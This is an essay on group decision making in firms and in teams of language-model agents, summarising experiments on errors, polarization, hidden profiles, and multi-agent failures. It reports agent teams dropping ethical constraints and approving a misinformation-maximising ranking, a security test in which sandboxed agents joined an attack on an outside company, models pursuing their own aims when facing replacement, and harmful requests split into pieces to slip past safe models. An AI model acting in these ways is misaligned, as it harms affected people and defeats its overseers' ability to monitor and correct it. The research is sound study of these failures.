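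Charness, Karni and Levin (2007), in *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people choose the option with the better chance of winning when they have to work out the chances. Participants saw a screen with six face-down cards on each side. In one arrangement, the left side had four black cards and two white, and the right side was all black. In the other, the left side had two black cards and four white, and the right side was all white. The arrangements were equally likely. A participant drew a card from the left, looked at it and put it back. The computer then announced which colour paid 30 cents, and the participant drew again from either side.

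If the first card was the winning colour, the right side is probably full of winners. The right side then wins six times in nine and the left side five, so the participant should switch to the right. If the first card was the losing colour, the left side wins four times in nine and the right side three, so she should stay with the left. People often have the opposite impulse, to stay with a side that has just won. The table gives the share of wrong choices, with the last two rows calculated from the individuals' error rates.

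| | After a winning card | After a losing card | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 19% | 40% | 29% |
| Pairs | 15% | 33% | 24% |
| Threes | 7% | 11% | 9% |
| Threes, if they only voted | 9% | 35% | 22% |
| Threes, if one correct member always convinced the rest | 1% | 6% | 4% |

The groups of three did much better than they would have by voting, so their members must have persuaded one another, though a correct member didn't always win the argument. Pairs did little better than individuals, and the difference was not statistically significant. There were only 21 groups of three, so their exact error rate is uncertain.

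When Charness and colleagues offered a simple choice between five and six chances in nine of winning $2, 9 of 104 individuals, 2 of 66 pairs and none of the 21 groups of three chose the worse odds. This suggests that the earlier errors came from misunderstanding rather than a preference for worse odds.

Baillon and colleagues also included choices between gambles in which the better one was hard to spot, and most people working alone picked the worse one. Among the students who later had to decide unanimously, 32 per cent of choices were right at first, so voting on those choices would have lowered the figure to 22 per cent. The unanimous groups were right 49 per cent of the time. Part of the improvement came from practice, since students who always worked alone also improved. The rest came from the nearly 40 per cent of groups in which someone stated the argument for the better gamble. Members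 of those groups kept choosing better when they were alone again.

### Games against other people

Teams also do well in games where they have to predict what an opponent will think. Charness and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Cooper and Kagel on signalling games, in which one player can learn something from the other's move. For example, a firm with low costs may charge a low price to show a possible competitor that entering the market would be unprofitable. Teams of two consistently played more strategically than individuals. In some cases they beat the "truth wins" benchmark, which assumes that a team succeeds whenever at least one of its members would have succeeded alone. If 30 per cent of individuals would find the best move, the benchmark for pairs is 51 per cent, so pairs that succeed more often than that must sometimes find moves that neither member would have found alone.

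Charness and colleagues also cite Blinder and Morgan, whose groups made better decisions than individuals on two tasks, one of them about monetary policy, and took no longer to make them. Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed this kind of research in a 2012 article called "Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions". Decisions that are better in this sense don't always lead to better outcomes, because two groups that each pursue their own interest more skilfully in a Prisoners' Dilemma will both end up worse off.

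Groups also usually do better than their average member, but not their best. Collins's *Group deliberation* cites Hill's 1982 review of 50 years of research, which found that groups were typically about as accurate as their second-best member. A firm could do better by asking only its best forecaster, but it may not know who that is, as in March's model of organizational learning.

### What discussion does to opinions

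Group polarization is the tendency of a group to end up further in the direction its members already leaned. Part of it follows from majority rule. If five managers rate how much risk to take on a scale from 0 to 10 and answer 8, 7, 7, 6 and 2, their average is 6, but a group that goes along with the most common answer will choose 7. Psychologists have mostly debated whether polarization occurs because members hear new arguments for the side they already favour or because they want to compare well with the others. In a 1986 meta-analysis, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both contribute and that the arguments matter more.

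Although groups can polarize, they sometimes make less extreme decisions than individuals. Adams and Ferreira (2010), in *Moderation in Groups*, studied bets on the date when the ice on Alaska's Tanana River would break up. Betting pools' guesses varied less than individuals' guesses, included fewer extreme dates and were closer to the historical pattern. A pool that settles on a date between its members' guesses will tend to produce these results. People guessing the date can also check their guesses against past records, while managers choosing how much risk to take may have no such records.

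Discussion can also fail to bring out what members know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile, a problem whose best answer members can find only by combining facts they hold separately. Suppose four managers are choosing between two suppliers. Supplier B has two advantages that all four know. Supplier A has four equally important advantages, but each manager knows only one, and no two know the same one. Each manager therefore knows two advantages of B and one of A, and arrives at the meeting in favour of B.

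The meeting may not change their minds, because a fact that only one of them knows is less likely to come up. If each manager has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he knows, a fact known to all four comes up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one. On average they will hear 1.5 of B's two advantages and 1.2 of A's four. They may also see little reason to keep talking, since they agree from the start.

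Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of this kind in a 2012 meta-analysis, *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up more of their unshared facts made better decisions. Hidden profiles are a serious problem for firms, which divide work among specialists so that people will know different things.

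Groups may also find it harder to give up a failing project. Escalation of commitment means putting more money into such a project because of what one has already spent on it. Whyte (1993) found that past spending influenced groups more than individuals. Majority rule could explain this. Suppose 30 per cent of people would fund a project on its prospects alone, and 80 per cent would fund it after the company had already spent millions. Groups of five deciding by majority vote would then fund it 16 per cent of the time in the first case and 94 per cent in the second. But Kerr and colleagues could find no other study comparing individuals and groups on past spending, so the support for a general claim about groups is thin.

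### Repairing the errors

Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman argued in *Cognitive Repairs* (1998) that organizations have many practices that compensate for their members' errors. One is Toyota's "five whys". When a machine stops, people tend to accept the first cause they find, so if a fuse has blown, they replace it. A worker who has to ask why five times may go on to find that an overload blew the fuse, that a dry bearing caused the overload, and that nobody had put the bearing on the maintenance schedule.

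Another repair is the Wall Street saying "Don't confuse brains with a bull market", which warns against what Levitt and March called superstitious learning. It is easy to remember, and a colleague can say it to a trader who would not say it to himself. Such repairs may work by making a good argument easier to win, like the argument for the better gamble in the Rotterdam groups. Heath and colleagues collected and classified practices but did not measure how much these helped. Like other routines, a repair can also stay in use after it stops being useful.

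A recent pair of experiments did measure the effect of one practice. In *Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making*, He, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate a subsidiary's profit and recommend how much to invest in it. Some participants saw its past results in small units, such as "5,000 thousand", and others saw the same results in large units, such as "5 million". The researchers told some participants that they would be evaluated on how well they justified their method, and others that they would be evaluated on how well they explained why their recommendation served the company's objectives.

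Participants judged on their method gave higher profit estimates and recommended more investment when the same sums of money were presented in larger numbers. Among those judged on the company's objectives, the difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, the subsidiary's net income was always the same, but it came from lasting sources in some cases and temporary ones in others. Participants judged on the company's objectives distinguished more between the two than those judged on their method.

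He and colleagues think that people judged on their method concentrate on whatever stands out in the figures. This is close to Simon's account of subgoal identification, except that here changing the evaluation reduced the effect. However, the participants worked alone, and the firm's objectives were clear. In a firm that is a coalition, as Cyert and March describe it, telling managers to serve the company's objectives may only lead them to argue about what those objectives are.

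### Strangers for an hour

Most of these groups met for an hour or less, had the same information and shared the winnings. Firms lack the last two advantages. A sales manager who hears a sound argument for cutting her budget has a reason to keep disagreeing, unlike a student playing for 30 cents a card. Groups of three did well on problems with a provable answer, but a firm's managers would probably do worse on the same problems if their departments stood to gain or lose.

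Firms also seldom decide by counting votes. If the boss listens to everyone and then follows her own first opinion, the group will make errors as often as bosses do, but if she usually goes along with the majority, it will behave like the groups of five in the table. An experiment that allows free discussion among equals provides little evidence about which is more common.

On the other hand, people in a firm have time to learn who is usually right about what, and they can write down a good argument so that nobody has to make it again. A firm can also deliberately assign a decision to people with different information. The strangers in the experiments could do none of this, so the results may also understate how well firms decide.

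The groups in these experiments probably most resemble a company committee that rarely meets, such as a hiring panel or a board's audit committee. Such a committee has a few members, an hour or two and one decision to make. But some members will have talked beforehand, and one or two may want the chairman's job.

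## Failures measured in teams of language-model agents

Researchers can fairly cheaply run the same team of artificial agents fifty times, or compare it with one agent that does all the work alone, and they can't do either with a company. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue the text it receives. An agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks, usually with tools such as web search. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that divide a task and exchange messages.

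The agents often run on the same model and differ only in their prompts, the instructions each one receives at the start. Suppose a magazine wants an article about electric bicycles that mentions no brands. A manager agent asks one agent to look up prices and another to look up safety records. Each sends back a few sentences, and a writer agent assembles the article. An agent can use only its context, which is limited in size and consists of its prompt, the messages it has received and its own earlier work. If the manager doesn't pass on the ban on brand names, the price agent won't have it in its context and will send back a list of brands. The article will then include brand names unless the writer agent removes them.

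### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of language-model agents with single agents running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with avoiding harm. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Ten of the tasks were assignments for a simulated consultancy, each modelled on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against. In one, a bank wants to raise the profit on its consumer loans by 25 per cent. In its data, poorer customers and some minority communities bring in the most money because they often extend their loans and pay late fees. The lender Countrywide paid $335 million to settle a case about this kind of discrimination.

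The consultancy's agents were managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another in turns, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent got a list of the same roles and an instruction to simulate their discussion before writing. Without that instruction, a team might do better only because its prompts suggested more points of view.

Language models then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for its value to the client and, separately, for how well it kept to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of the principles it trains its models to follow. Shen and colleagues call the second an ethics score, though they say it measures only whether the models keep to their developer's guidelines.

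The other two tasks were software projects. A project manager agent divided the work into tickets, coding agents wrote the parts, and each part needed another coding agent's approval. One program had to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which false articles tended to get more views, maximizing views while keeping misinformation low. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers could run the programs and count the views, false articles, costs and missed cases, so nobody had to judge the results.

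### Better business, worse conduct

Across the 12 tasks, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, scored higher on average than single agents on the business goal and lower on ethics. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shen and colleagues give the scores for the bank's assignment on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Business | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.1 | 1.0 |
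| Team | 0.8 | 0.35 |

The single agent refused to target the bank's most profitable customers and proposed programs to improve borrowers' finances. The team proposed finding districts where households earn less than $45,000 and selling those households loans with automatic offers to refinance. It also recommended keeping records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

Over repeated runs, the team's scores on this assignment hardly overlapped with those of single agents on the same model. The team made one trade-off fairly reliably, and the single agents reliably made another. A bank that asked one agent in March and a team in May would probably get opposite advice on the same facts, so its policy would depend on which it had asked.

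Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics, on a 1-to-7 scale, over the ten consultancy assignments. Some of this gap came from refusals, which score close to 7 and were more common among single agents. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Single agents that wrote a proposal averaged 5.75, so the teams' proposals averaged about 3.5, between "several ethical shortcomings" and partial compliance. The gap also appeared within assignments, so it did not arise just because single agents refused the worst assignments and answered the easy ones. On selling painkillers, for example, single agents scored 5.16 and teams 3.42.

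A language model might also give a proposal a higher score for cautious wording. Shen and colleagues therefore paid members of the public to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them whether a team or a single agent had written each one. The raters had to ignore a proposal's tone and judge what would happen if a company followed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 on average and teams 0.38, while the language models gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.57, so people and models agreed much more about the overall difference between single agents and teams than about particular proposals. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement between people and models was noise among the raters.

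### Dropped constraints and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and code to find out why the teams did worse, and name two main causes. One is that dividing a task can give the work to one agent and the limits on it to another. In one run of the news project, one agent wrote documentation that gave reducing misinformation as a goal, but another wrote the ranking code, which placed an article higher the more likely it was to be false. The team's 50 articles were 88 per cent misinformation and had 4.1 million views, while the single agent's were 20 per cent misinformation and had 2.7 million. The ranking would be a sensible way to list suspect articles for a human moderator, so it may not have been a deliberate bid for views. Neither agent saw the other's work, so neither could notice the mismatch.

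Asking another agent for approval didn't help much. In a different run, a coding agent that had received no instructions about misinformation came up with a strategy that maximized it, then asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced program itself, but it approved the strategy without comment. Reviewing agents usually ran the existing tests and didn't check whether the new work conflicted with their own. This resembles the local rationality of departments, except that these agents had no departmental interests to defend.

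The other cause is poor coordination between agents that raise objections and agents that don't. In the consultancy, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, simply did them. They often ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns, and they stopped writing to agents that refused to take part, so the final proposal came from the remaining agents.

A rough calculation suggests how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model working alone refuses an assignment 80 per cent of the time. If objectors simply drop out, a team of eight refuses only when all eight object. If they decide independently, the team refuses about 17 per cent of the time (0.8⁸), even though each agent is as likely to object as it would be alone. Agents in a real team influence one another, which could raise or lower the figure. Shen and colleagues found that agents also tended to accommodate each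 other, adding a warning to a harmful suggestion instead of rejecting it.

Earlier research had shown that someone can get forbidden help from safe models by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces. In these teams the division of labour had a similar effect, although nobody was trying to produce it. The evidence for both causes comes from reading transcripts. A stronger test would give every agent the full list of constraints, or make every objection reach the communication director, and then measure how much of the gap remained.

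Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied how constraints get lost between agents in ordinary office work. In their main example, several customer-service agents can each offer a dissatisfied customer money up to a set limit, and the company also caps each customer's total. If the limit were £40 per agent and the cap £100, the support, billing and retention agents could each pay £40 and stay within their limits, but the total would exceed the cap by £20. The customer is content and the task counts as complete, so a test that only checks for completed tasks will miss the failure.

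Ma and colleagues list 13 risks of this kind. For example, two agents may approve each other's requests, or may seem to confirm a claim independently when both took it from the same source. An agent with wide access may pass restricted information to someone who isn't entitled to it. They blame the interaction only if a record shows where the agents' work met, how that contact contributed to the breach and which rule it broke. This guards against counting every mistake in a team as a failure of teamwork.

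In one study, researchers built five small simulated workplaces to observe some of the ways teams of language-model agents can fail, and varied conditions such as deadlines and incentives. Agents repeatedly broke constraints under the different organizational rules examined. Tracing a failure to a particular handoff helped the researchers change the workflow that allowed it. Because they designed the workplaces to make such failures visible, the results don't indicate how often the failures happen in companies that use agents.

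### Which teams have the problem

The gap between teams and single agents depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, released three months after Opus 4.1. The table shows how the ethics score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when a team replaced a single agent:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy assignments | −0.483 | −0.045 |
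| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | No significant improvement |

The teams' business advantage also nearly disappeared in the first two rows, falling from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy. On the news task, Opus 4.5 scored better on ethics both alone and in teams, so the gap between single agents and teams remained. A few Opus 4.5 teams still produced proposals with very low ethics scores, on an assignment about a car plant and one about an election.

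Anthropic had specifically tested how safely Opus 4.5 acts as an agent, including when it uses email. Shen and colleagues hypothesize that it also received extra training for such situations.

Teams of Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but teams of two OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, perhaps because OpenAI hadn't trained it on anything like Claude's constitution. Teams of GPT-5 mini often did worse than single agents on the business goal because they failed to send emails or format them properly. All five models date from 2025, so the results may not apply to later ones.

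The structure of the team mattered much less. Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with structures that were hierarchical, flat, centred on one agent or randomly connected. Hierarchies and central hubs slightly lowered both scores. The share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics made a clear difference. The organizations with the best trade-offs, meaning that no other did better on one score without doing worse on the other, had either only such agents or none. Adding a few of them to a team that had none lowered its ethics score and gained little for the client.

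In the software projects, single agents running on Opus 4.1 scored about 0.95 on ethics, while teams of two, four or eight scored between 0.75 and 0.85.

Shen and colleagues say that simple forms of review did not close the gap, but they give no results for them. The approvals in the software team are better evidence, since they were part of the design and the misinformation still got through. Monitoring agents and organization-wide rules remain untested suggestions.

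They claim only that there are realistic tasks on which one agent keeps to its developer's guidelines and a team of the same agents does not. They don't claim that every model behaves this way, or that they have measured ethics in any wider sense. They also chose tasks in which profit and good conduct conflict, so the results provide little evidence about work without such a conflict.

### Which tasks suit a team

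Other studies have examined whether teams finish the work at all. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues published *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (LLM stands for large language model), which sorts failures into 14 kinds in three groups. The first group comes from how people specify the system and its roles, and includes agents ignoring the task's requirements or repeating finished steps. The second comes from poor coordination, as when an agent withholds information another one needs. The third comes from poor checking, and includes stopping before the work is done. The misinformation in the news project involved all three, since the ticket left out a constraint, the coding agents didn't compare their work and the reviewer approved the result.

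*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teams do better than single agents, which can't be learned from classifying failures. It compared single agents with several kinds of team on different tasks, using models from three families. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Agents that worked separately without checking one another let far more errors through than agents with a coordinator.

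These results resemble those of the NK simulations, in which dividing a firm causes trouble when decisions in one part affect another. A team can compare revenue and debt in parallel, but it can't plan the fourth step of a recipe before it knows how the third will turn out. Messages between agents also take up context that the agents could have used for the task. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent could already do a task fairly well. If that holds, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve, though people may also give better models harder tasks.

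### The same agents under different rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the agents and their incentives the same and changed only how they dealt with one another. Four buyers and four sellers could each trade one item per period. The buyers valued the item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain is 120, reached when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs: (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65). Chupilkin ran ten markets of five periods for each combination of five trading rules and four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

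| Rule | How agents trade | Share of possible gains | Buyers' part of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits a sealed price, and the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | Under half |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive one at a time and accept an offer or post their own | 71.5% | Under half |
| Posted offers | Sellers name prices, and buyers take one or pass | 66.5% | 83.7% |
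| Posted bids | Buyers name prices, and sellers take one or pass | 66.2% | 14.3% |
| Bilateral bargaining | The program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each side makes one proposal | 56.4% | About half |

Whichever side named the prices made such generous offers that the other side got most of the gains. Buyers got 84 per cent of the gains when sellers named the prices and 14 per cent when buyers did. A fixed habit, such as always splitting the difference, would not produce such different shares.

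Some of the loss in bilateral bargaining comes from random pairing. Even if every agent named its true limit, some good buyers would be paired with expensive sellers, and the average gain would be 101 out of 120, or 84 per cent. The agents got 56 per cent, so most of the loss came from how they bid. In a call market, honest bids would yield the full 120.

The ranking of the models also depended on the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the four in the call market, with 100 per cent of the gains, and the worst in the continuous auction, with 35 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 81 per cent in the continuous auction and 33 per cent in bilateral bargaining. A company that tested models under one rule and used them under another could easily pick the wrong model.

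These agents were traders with opposed interests, not a team with a common goal, and the experiment used a single set of values and costs. It supports the modest conclusion that one can't predict a group's results from its members without knowing the rules they work under. Earlier experiments with mock juries and committees suggested the same.

### Long runs

A team may start well and then deteriorate. Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, simulated a year at a software company with 15 agents acting as bosses, managers and workers in three departments. Yearly goals became quarterly, monthly and weekly plans, and the system kept a record of finished work for use in later tasks. They ran the simulation with six models, none of them recent, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

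They compared how the work was spread over 11 worker roles with the spread experts had recommended. Stronger models, such as Gemini and DeepSeek, used more of the roles and came closer to the recommendation. Weaker ones, such as GLM-4-Flash, kept giving work to the same few agents, though the system let them use the others. The experts' recommendation is one view of how such a company should work, but a team that leaves most of its specialists idle loses much of the benefit of having them.

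Zhu and colleagues also checked how much of each plan the agents carried out:

| Model | Monthly goals met on time | Monthly goals met eventually | Weekly goals met on time | Weekly goals met eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 93% | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 91% | 71% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 82% | 79% | 93% |
| GLM-4-Flash | No usable plans | No usable plans | 58% | 68% |

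Llama 3.1 70B produced no plans clear enough to check. Every model that managed both kinds of plan finished more of its weekly goals than its monthly ones, which fits the researchers' view that agents have difficulty holding on to an intention as they break it down and revise it. Another Gemini model wrote the checklists, which may have raised Gemini's score.

Groups of agents without a task tend to settle into a narrow range of ideas. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents talk for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no topic, roles or goal. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. To measure how far a conversation had moved, they turned each block of ten rounds into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computed the distance between blocks. The distance is 0 for identical texts and grows as their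 meanings differ.

In 15 conversations of 1,000 rounds, the average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was only 0.19. The agents kept using new words but said much the same things. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely.

Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, and none reliably helped. They mixed models from different developers, added more agents, changed the prompts, removed the agents' memory and used models with weaker safety training. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased one model's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its range of meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more diverse made separate conversations differ from one another, but only because each had degenerated into different nonsense. More capable models did no better than weaker ones.

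March's simulated organization also stopped learning once its members agreed, and new recruits kept it learning. Here, the researchers inserted random text every 30 rounds, but it did not have that effect. Teamwork doesn't seem to cause the slowdown, because a single model that kept reading its own output slowed down similarly. Kong and colleagues suspect that models increasingly repeat patterns already present in the conversation. Teams in actual use usually have a task and receive new information as they work, so they may drift less.

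### Outside the laboratory

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that many safety properties don't carry over from individual agents to groups. Each member may be easy to monitor or correct even if the group is not, and a group may have dangerous abilities that no member has. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports that in July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a security test joined an attack on an outside company.

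Anthropic has tested a manager for an agent in a setting with much lower stakes. In 2025 it had a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, partly because staff could talk it into discounts. In the next phase, Anthropic added a second Claude agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, as chief executive.

By Anthropic's account, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of items given away fell by half. But the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The shop began to make money, though Anthropic thought this might have happened despite the chief executive. Anthropic had also given Claudius newer models, better tools and a procedure that required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and it considered the procedure one of the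 most useful changes. With so many changes at once and only one shop, nobody can say how much difference the chief executive made.

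## Whether the explanations carry over to groups of AI agents

A team of AI agents that loses track of a constraint or ignores an objection behaves much like a badly run firm. The resemblance isn't enough to show how to fix the team, because the right fix depends on the cause. Departments that ignore each other because they are overloaded, for example, need different help from departments that are rivals. The explanations for inconsistent decisions in firms rely on facts about people, who get tired, forget things, want promotion and eventually leave, and only some of these facts also hold for language-model agents. Few experiments have separated the causes, so most of the comparison between firms and agent teams has to rest on argument.

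### Attention and information

Limited attention should carry over to AI agents, because an agent can use only what fits in its context. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) treats a limited context as a form of bounded rationality. He concludes that designers who want a reliable group should focus more on its structure than on training each agent.

He draws on Simon's parable of two watchmakers who must restart their current assembly whenever someone interrupts them. One puts all 1,000 parts together in one sequence. The other makes stable pieces of ten parts, then joins the pieces. Simon estimated that the second would work about four thousand times faster, even if interruptions were fairly rare. An agent that runs out of context halfway through a long task is much like the first watchmaker, unless it has stored some finished pieces.

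A firm has one finance director, but a system can run 20 copies of an agent and give each a goal to watch, so it doesn't have to neglect any goal for lack of time. However, 20 goals form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, any of which might conflict. The copies could check them all if somebody thought to ask, but finding a conflict doesn't resolve it. The company that kept switching between plans P and S could see all the figures from the start but lacked a ranking.

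Information should stay divided in teams of agents too, since dividing the reading is a large part of the reason for having a team. If ten agents read 100 pages each and pass everything on, each must take in 1,000 pages, and one agent could have done that alone. Messages are easy to send, but they take up context when another agent reads them. If each of ten agents sends a page to all the others, every agent has nine pages to read, and with 100 agents it has 99. Agents therefore send summaries, and constraints get lost in summaries. Agents have one advantage over the committees that failed to pool their facts, because a program can make every agent list its findings before any of them states a preference, and can check that they have done so.

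Sometimes a designer wants to keep information from some of the agents. Waites built a writing system in which an agent called the Composer drafts a text from sources, and the Corroborator checks each claim against them. The Critic sees the draft but not the sources, so it has to judge whether the text makes sense to a reader who doesn't know them. A human reviewer who is told not to look at the sources can do so anyway, but the system gives the Critic no way to open them.

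Waites reports that the system completed 69 per cent of 474 small writing tasks. The Corroborator found at least one unsupported claim in 52 per cent of the 733 documents it checked. In one task, the Composer had to summarize a literature review, but its only source was a list of search results. It invented themes in its first draft. By the fourth draft it refused to invent them and offered four alternatives, and the Critic scored this draft high enough to pass.

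This evidence is weak. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign that the checking works, but tossing a coin would produce the same split, and no panel of experts checked the verdicts. He ran no controlled comparison with a single agent or with a team whose members could all see the sources. He also says that the system drafted the article about itself under his direction. Shen and colleagues' results are evidence against putting structure before training, because the gap between teams and single agents depended much more on the model than on the team's structure.

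### Copies and their interests

Conflicting private interests ought to matter less among AI agents. Agents that run on the same model share its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. They have no careers or salaries to protect, and they share any aims the model acquired in training.

But the conflict returns if a designer prompts one copy to keep unit costs low and another to keep customers' waits short. The two will disagree much as production and sales departments do. Chupilkin's buyers and sellers ran on the same model in each market and still failed to make many profitable trades. Unlike a chief executive dealing with a sales manager, though, a designer can change an agent's goal in a minute by rewriting its prompt.

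Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, expect conflicts to arise even when nobody writes them into the prompts. In economics, a principal delegates work to an agent who knows things that the principal doesn't. They apply this to a supervisor agent, which can't see everything the agents under it have read, can't interpret their weights and usually doesn't see their reasoning. This would do little harm if all the agents wanted the same result and reported truthfully. But Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models pursued aims of their own, for example when they faced replacement.

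They illustrate the problem with a gold mine, which earns $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 if he doesn't. Hard work raises his chance from one in three to two in three, but the owner can't see how hard he works. On a fixed wage he takes it easy, and the mine earns $1,000 on average before wages. Suppose the miner would need $30 to make up for the effort of working hard. A $90 bonus for finding gold pays him $60 on average if he works hard and $30 if he doesn't, and the $30 difference is just enough to make the effort worthwhile. The owner's average income after paying the bonus is $1,440.

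The miner behaves sensibly under both contracts, and only the result for the mine changes. This fits Gibbons's reading of March, in which an organization can look irrational even when its members aren't. The example also suggests a different remedy from Waites's. If a supervisor receives misleading reports because its agents have their own aims, more context won't help unless the supervisor can also check the reports or change what the agents gain from misleading it.

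It is unclear what the equivalent of the $90 would be for a language model. Developers can change what they reward in training, and a designer can stop using an agent that performs badly, but neither pays the agent for doing this job. The kind of failure that Rauba and colleagues want to explain can also happen without conflicting aims, as the airline's fares and the coding agents' misinformation ranking showed.

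The principal-agent approach fits best when the agents work for different owners, such as a shopper's agent negotiating with a retailer's. "An Economy of AI Agents", a 2025 survey by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, covers this wider setting, including how agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision might change markets and organizations, and what institutions such markets would need. Hadfield and Koh treat much of this as open, including how the agents will deal with one another.

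Copies of a model also share errors. Five people who each get a problem wrong 30 per cent of the time do better by voting, provided they err independently. If five copies of a model all fail on the same 30 per cent of problems, their vote will still be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and it will be unanimous. A manager who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will then be confident in the wrong answers.

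### Memory and turnover

When an experienced clerk leaves, a company loses whatever she knew and never wrote down. In one sense agents have far higher turnover, since an agent often starts a task with only its prompt and the files someone gives it. But its skills are in the weights, which every copy has, and a new copy can receive the old one's complete records. In Waites's system, the agents keep no memories of their own. A catalogue stores drafts, verdicts and scores, though Waites hasn't shown that consulting it improves the writing.

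Losing knowledge through turnover should therefore be a smaller problem for agents than for firms, at least for anything in the records. The reasons behind a rule are easier to lose than the rule itself. If the records include a rule to order parts six weeks ahead but don't mention that the parts come by sea, a new copy of an agent, like a new employee, won't know to reconsider the rule when the parts start coming by air.

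Turnover also helped in March's simulation, because recruits brought beliefs that the organization had lost. Adding another copy of the same model brings no new beliefs. Switching to a different model does, but it replaces every agent at once. On the consultancy assignments, teams running on Claude Opus 4.5 behaved quite differently from teams running on the version released three months earlier. A company that upgraded its agents could therefore reverse a decision it had made shortly before the upgrade, even though its instructions and data were the same.

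Learning from local results changes in a similar way. An agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so it doesn't become better at a method simply by using it, and one source of competency traps disappears. But agents can learn from notes, and shared notes can turn one agent's bad luck into a policy. Take the earlier choice between a sure 4 and an option that pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. The second is better on average. Here is how often ten agents would give it up:

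| How the agents learn | Average share who give up the better option | Chance that all ten give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Each tries it once and decides alone | 50% | 0.1% |
| One tries it, and the others follow its note | 50% | 50% |
| All try it once and pool their results, dropping it if the average is below 4 | 17% | 17% |

A shared memory can make a group wiser or more superstitious, depending on whether the agents collect results before they draw a lesson. Firms face the same choice when they decide whether to write a policy after one bad experience, although employees don't always read such policies.

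### A survey on coherence

In a 2023 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that any system tends to become less coherent as it becomes more intelligent. He called this the hot mess theory. It is a bolder claim than that teams of agents will be inconsistent for the same reasons as firms. He was responding to the common worry that an AI much cleverer than people would single-mindedly pursue some slightly wrong goal. He thought this worry assumed that such an AI would be far more coherent than any person or institution, and he tested the assumption with a small survey.

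Fourteen people Sohl-Dickstein knew took part, all of whom had or were working towards a doctorate and had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, which included machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human organizations. Five raters ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked the coherence raters how well a single fixed goal explained each entity's behaviour, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. He didn't tell any of them his hypothesis.

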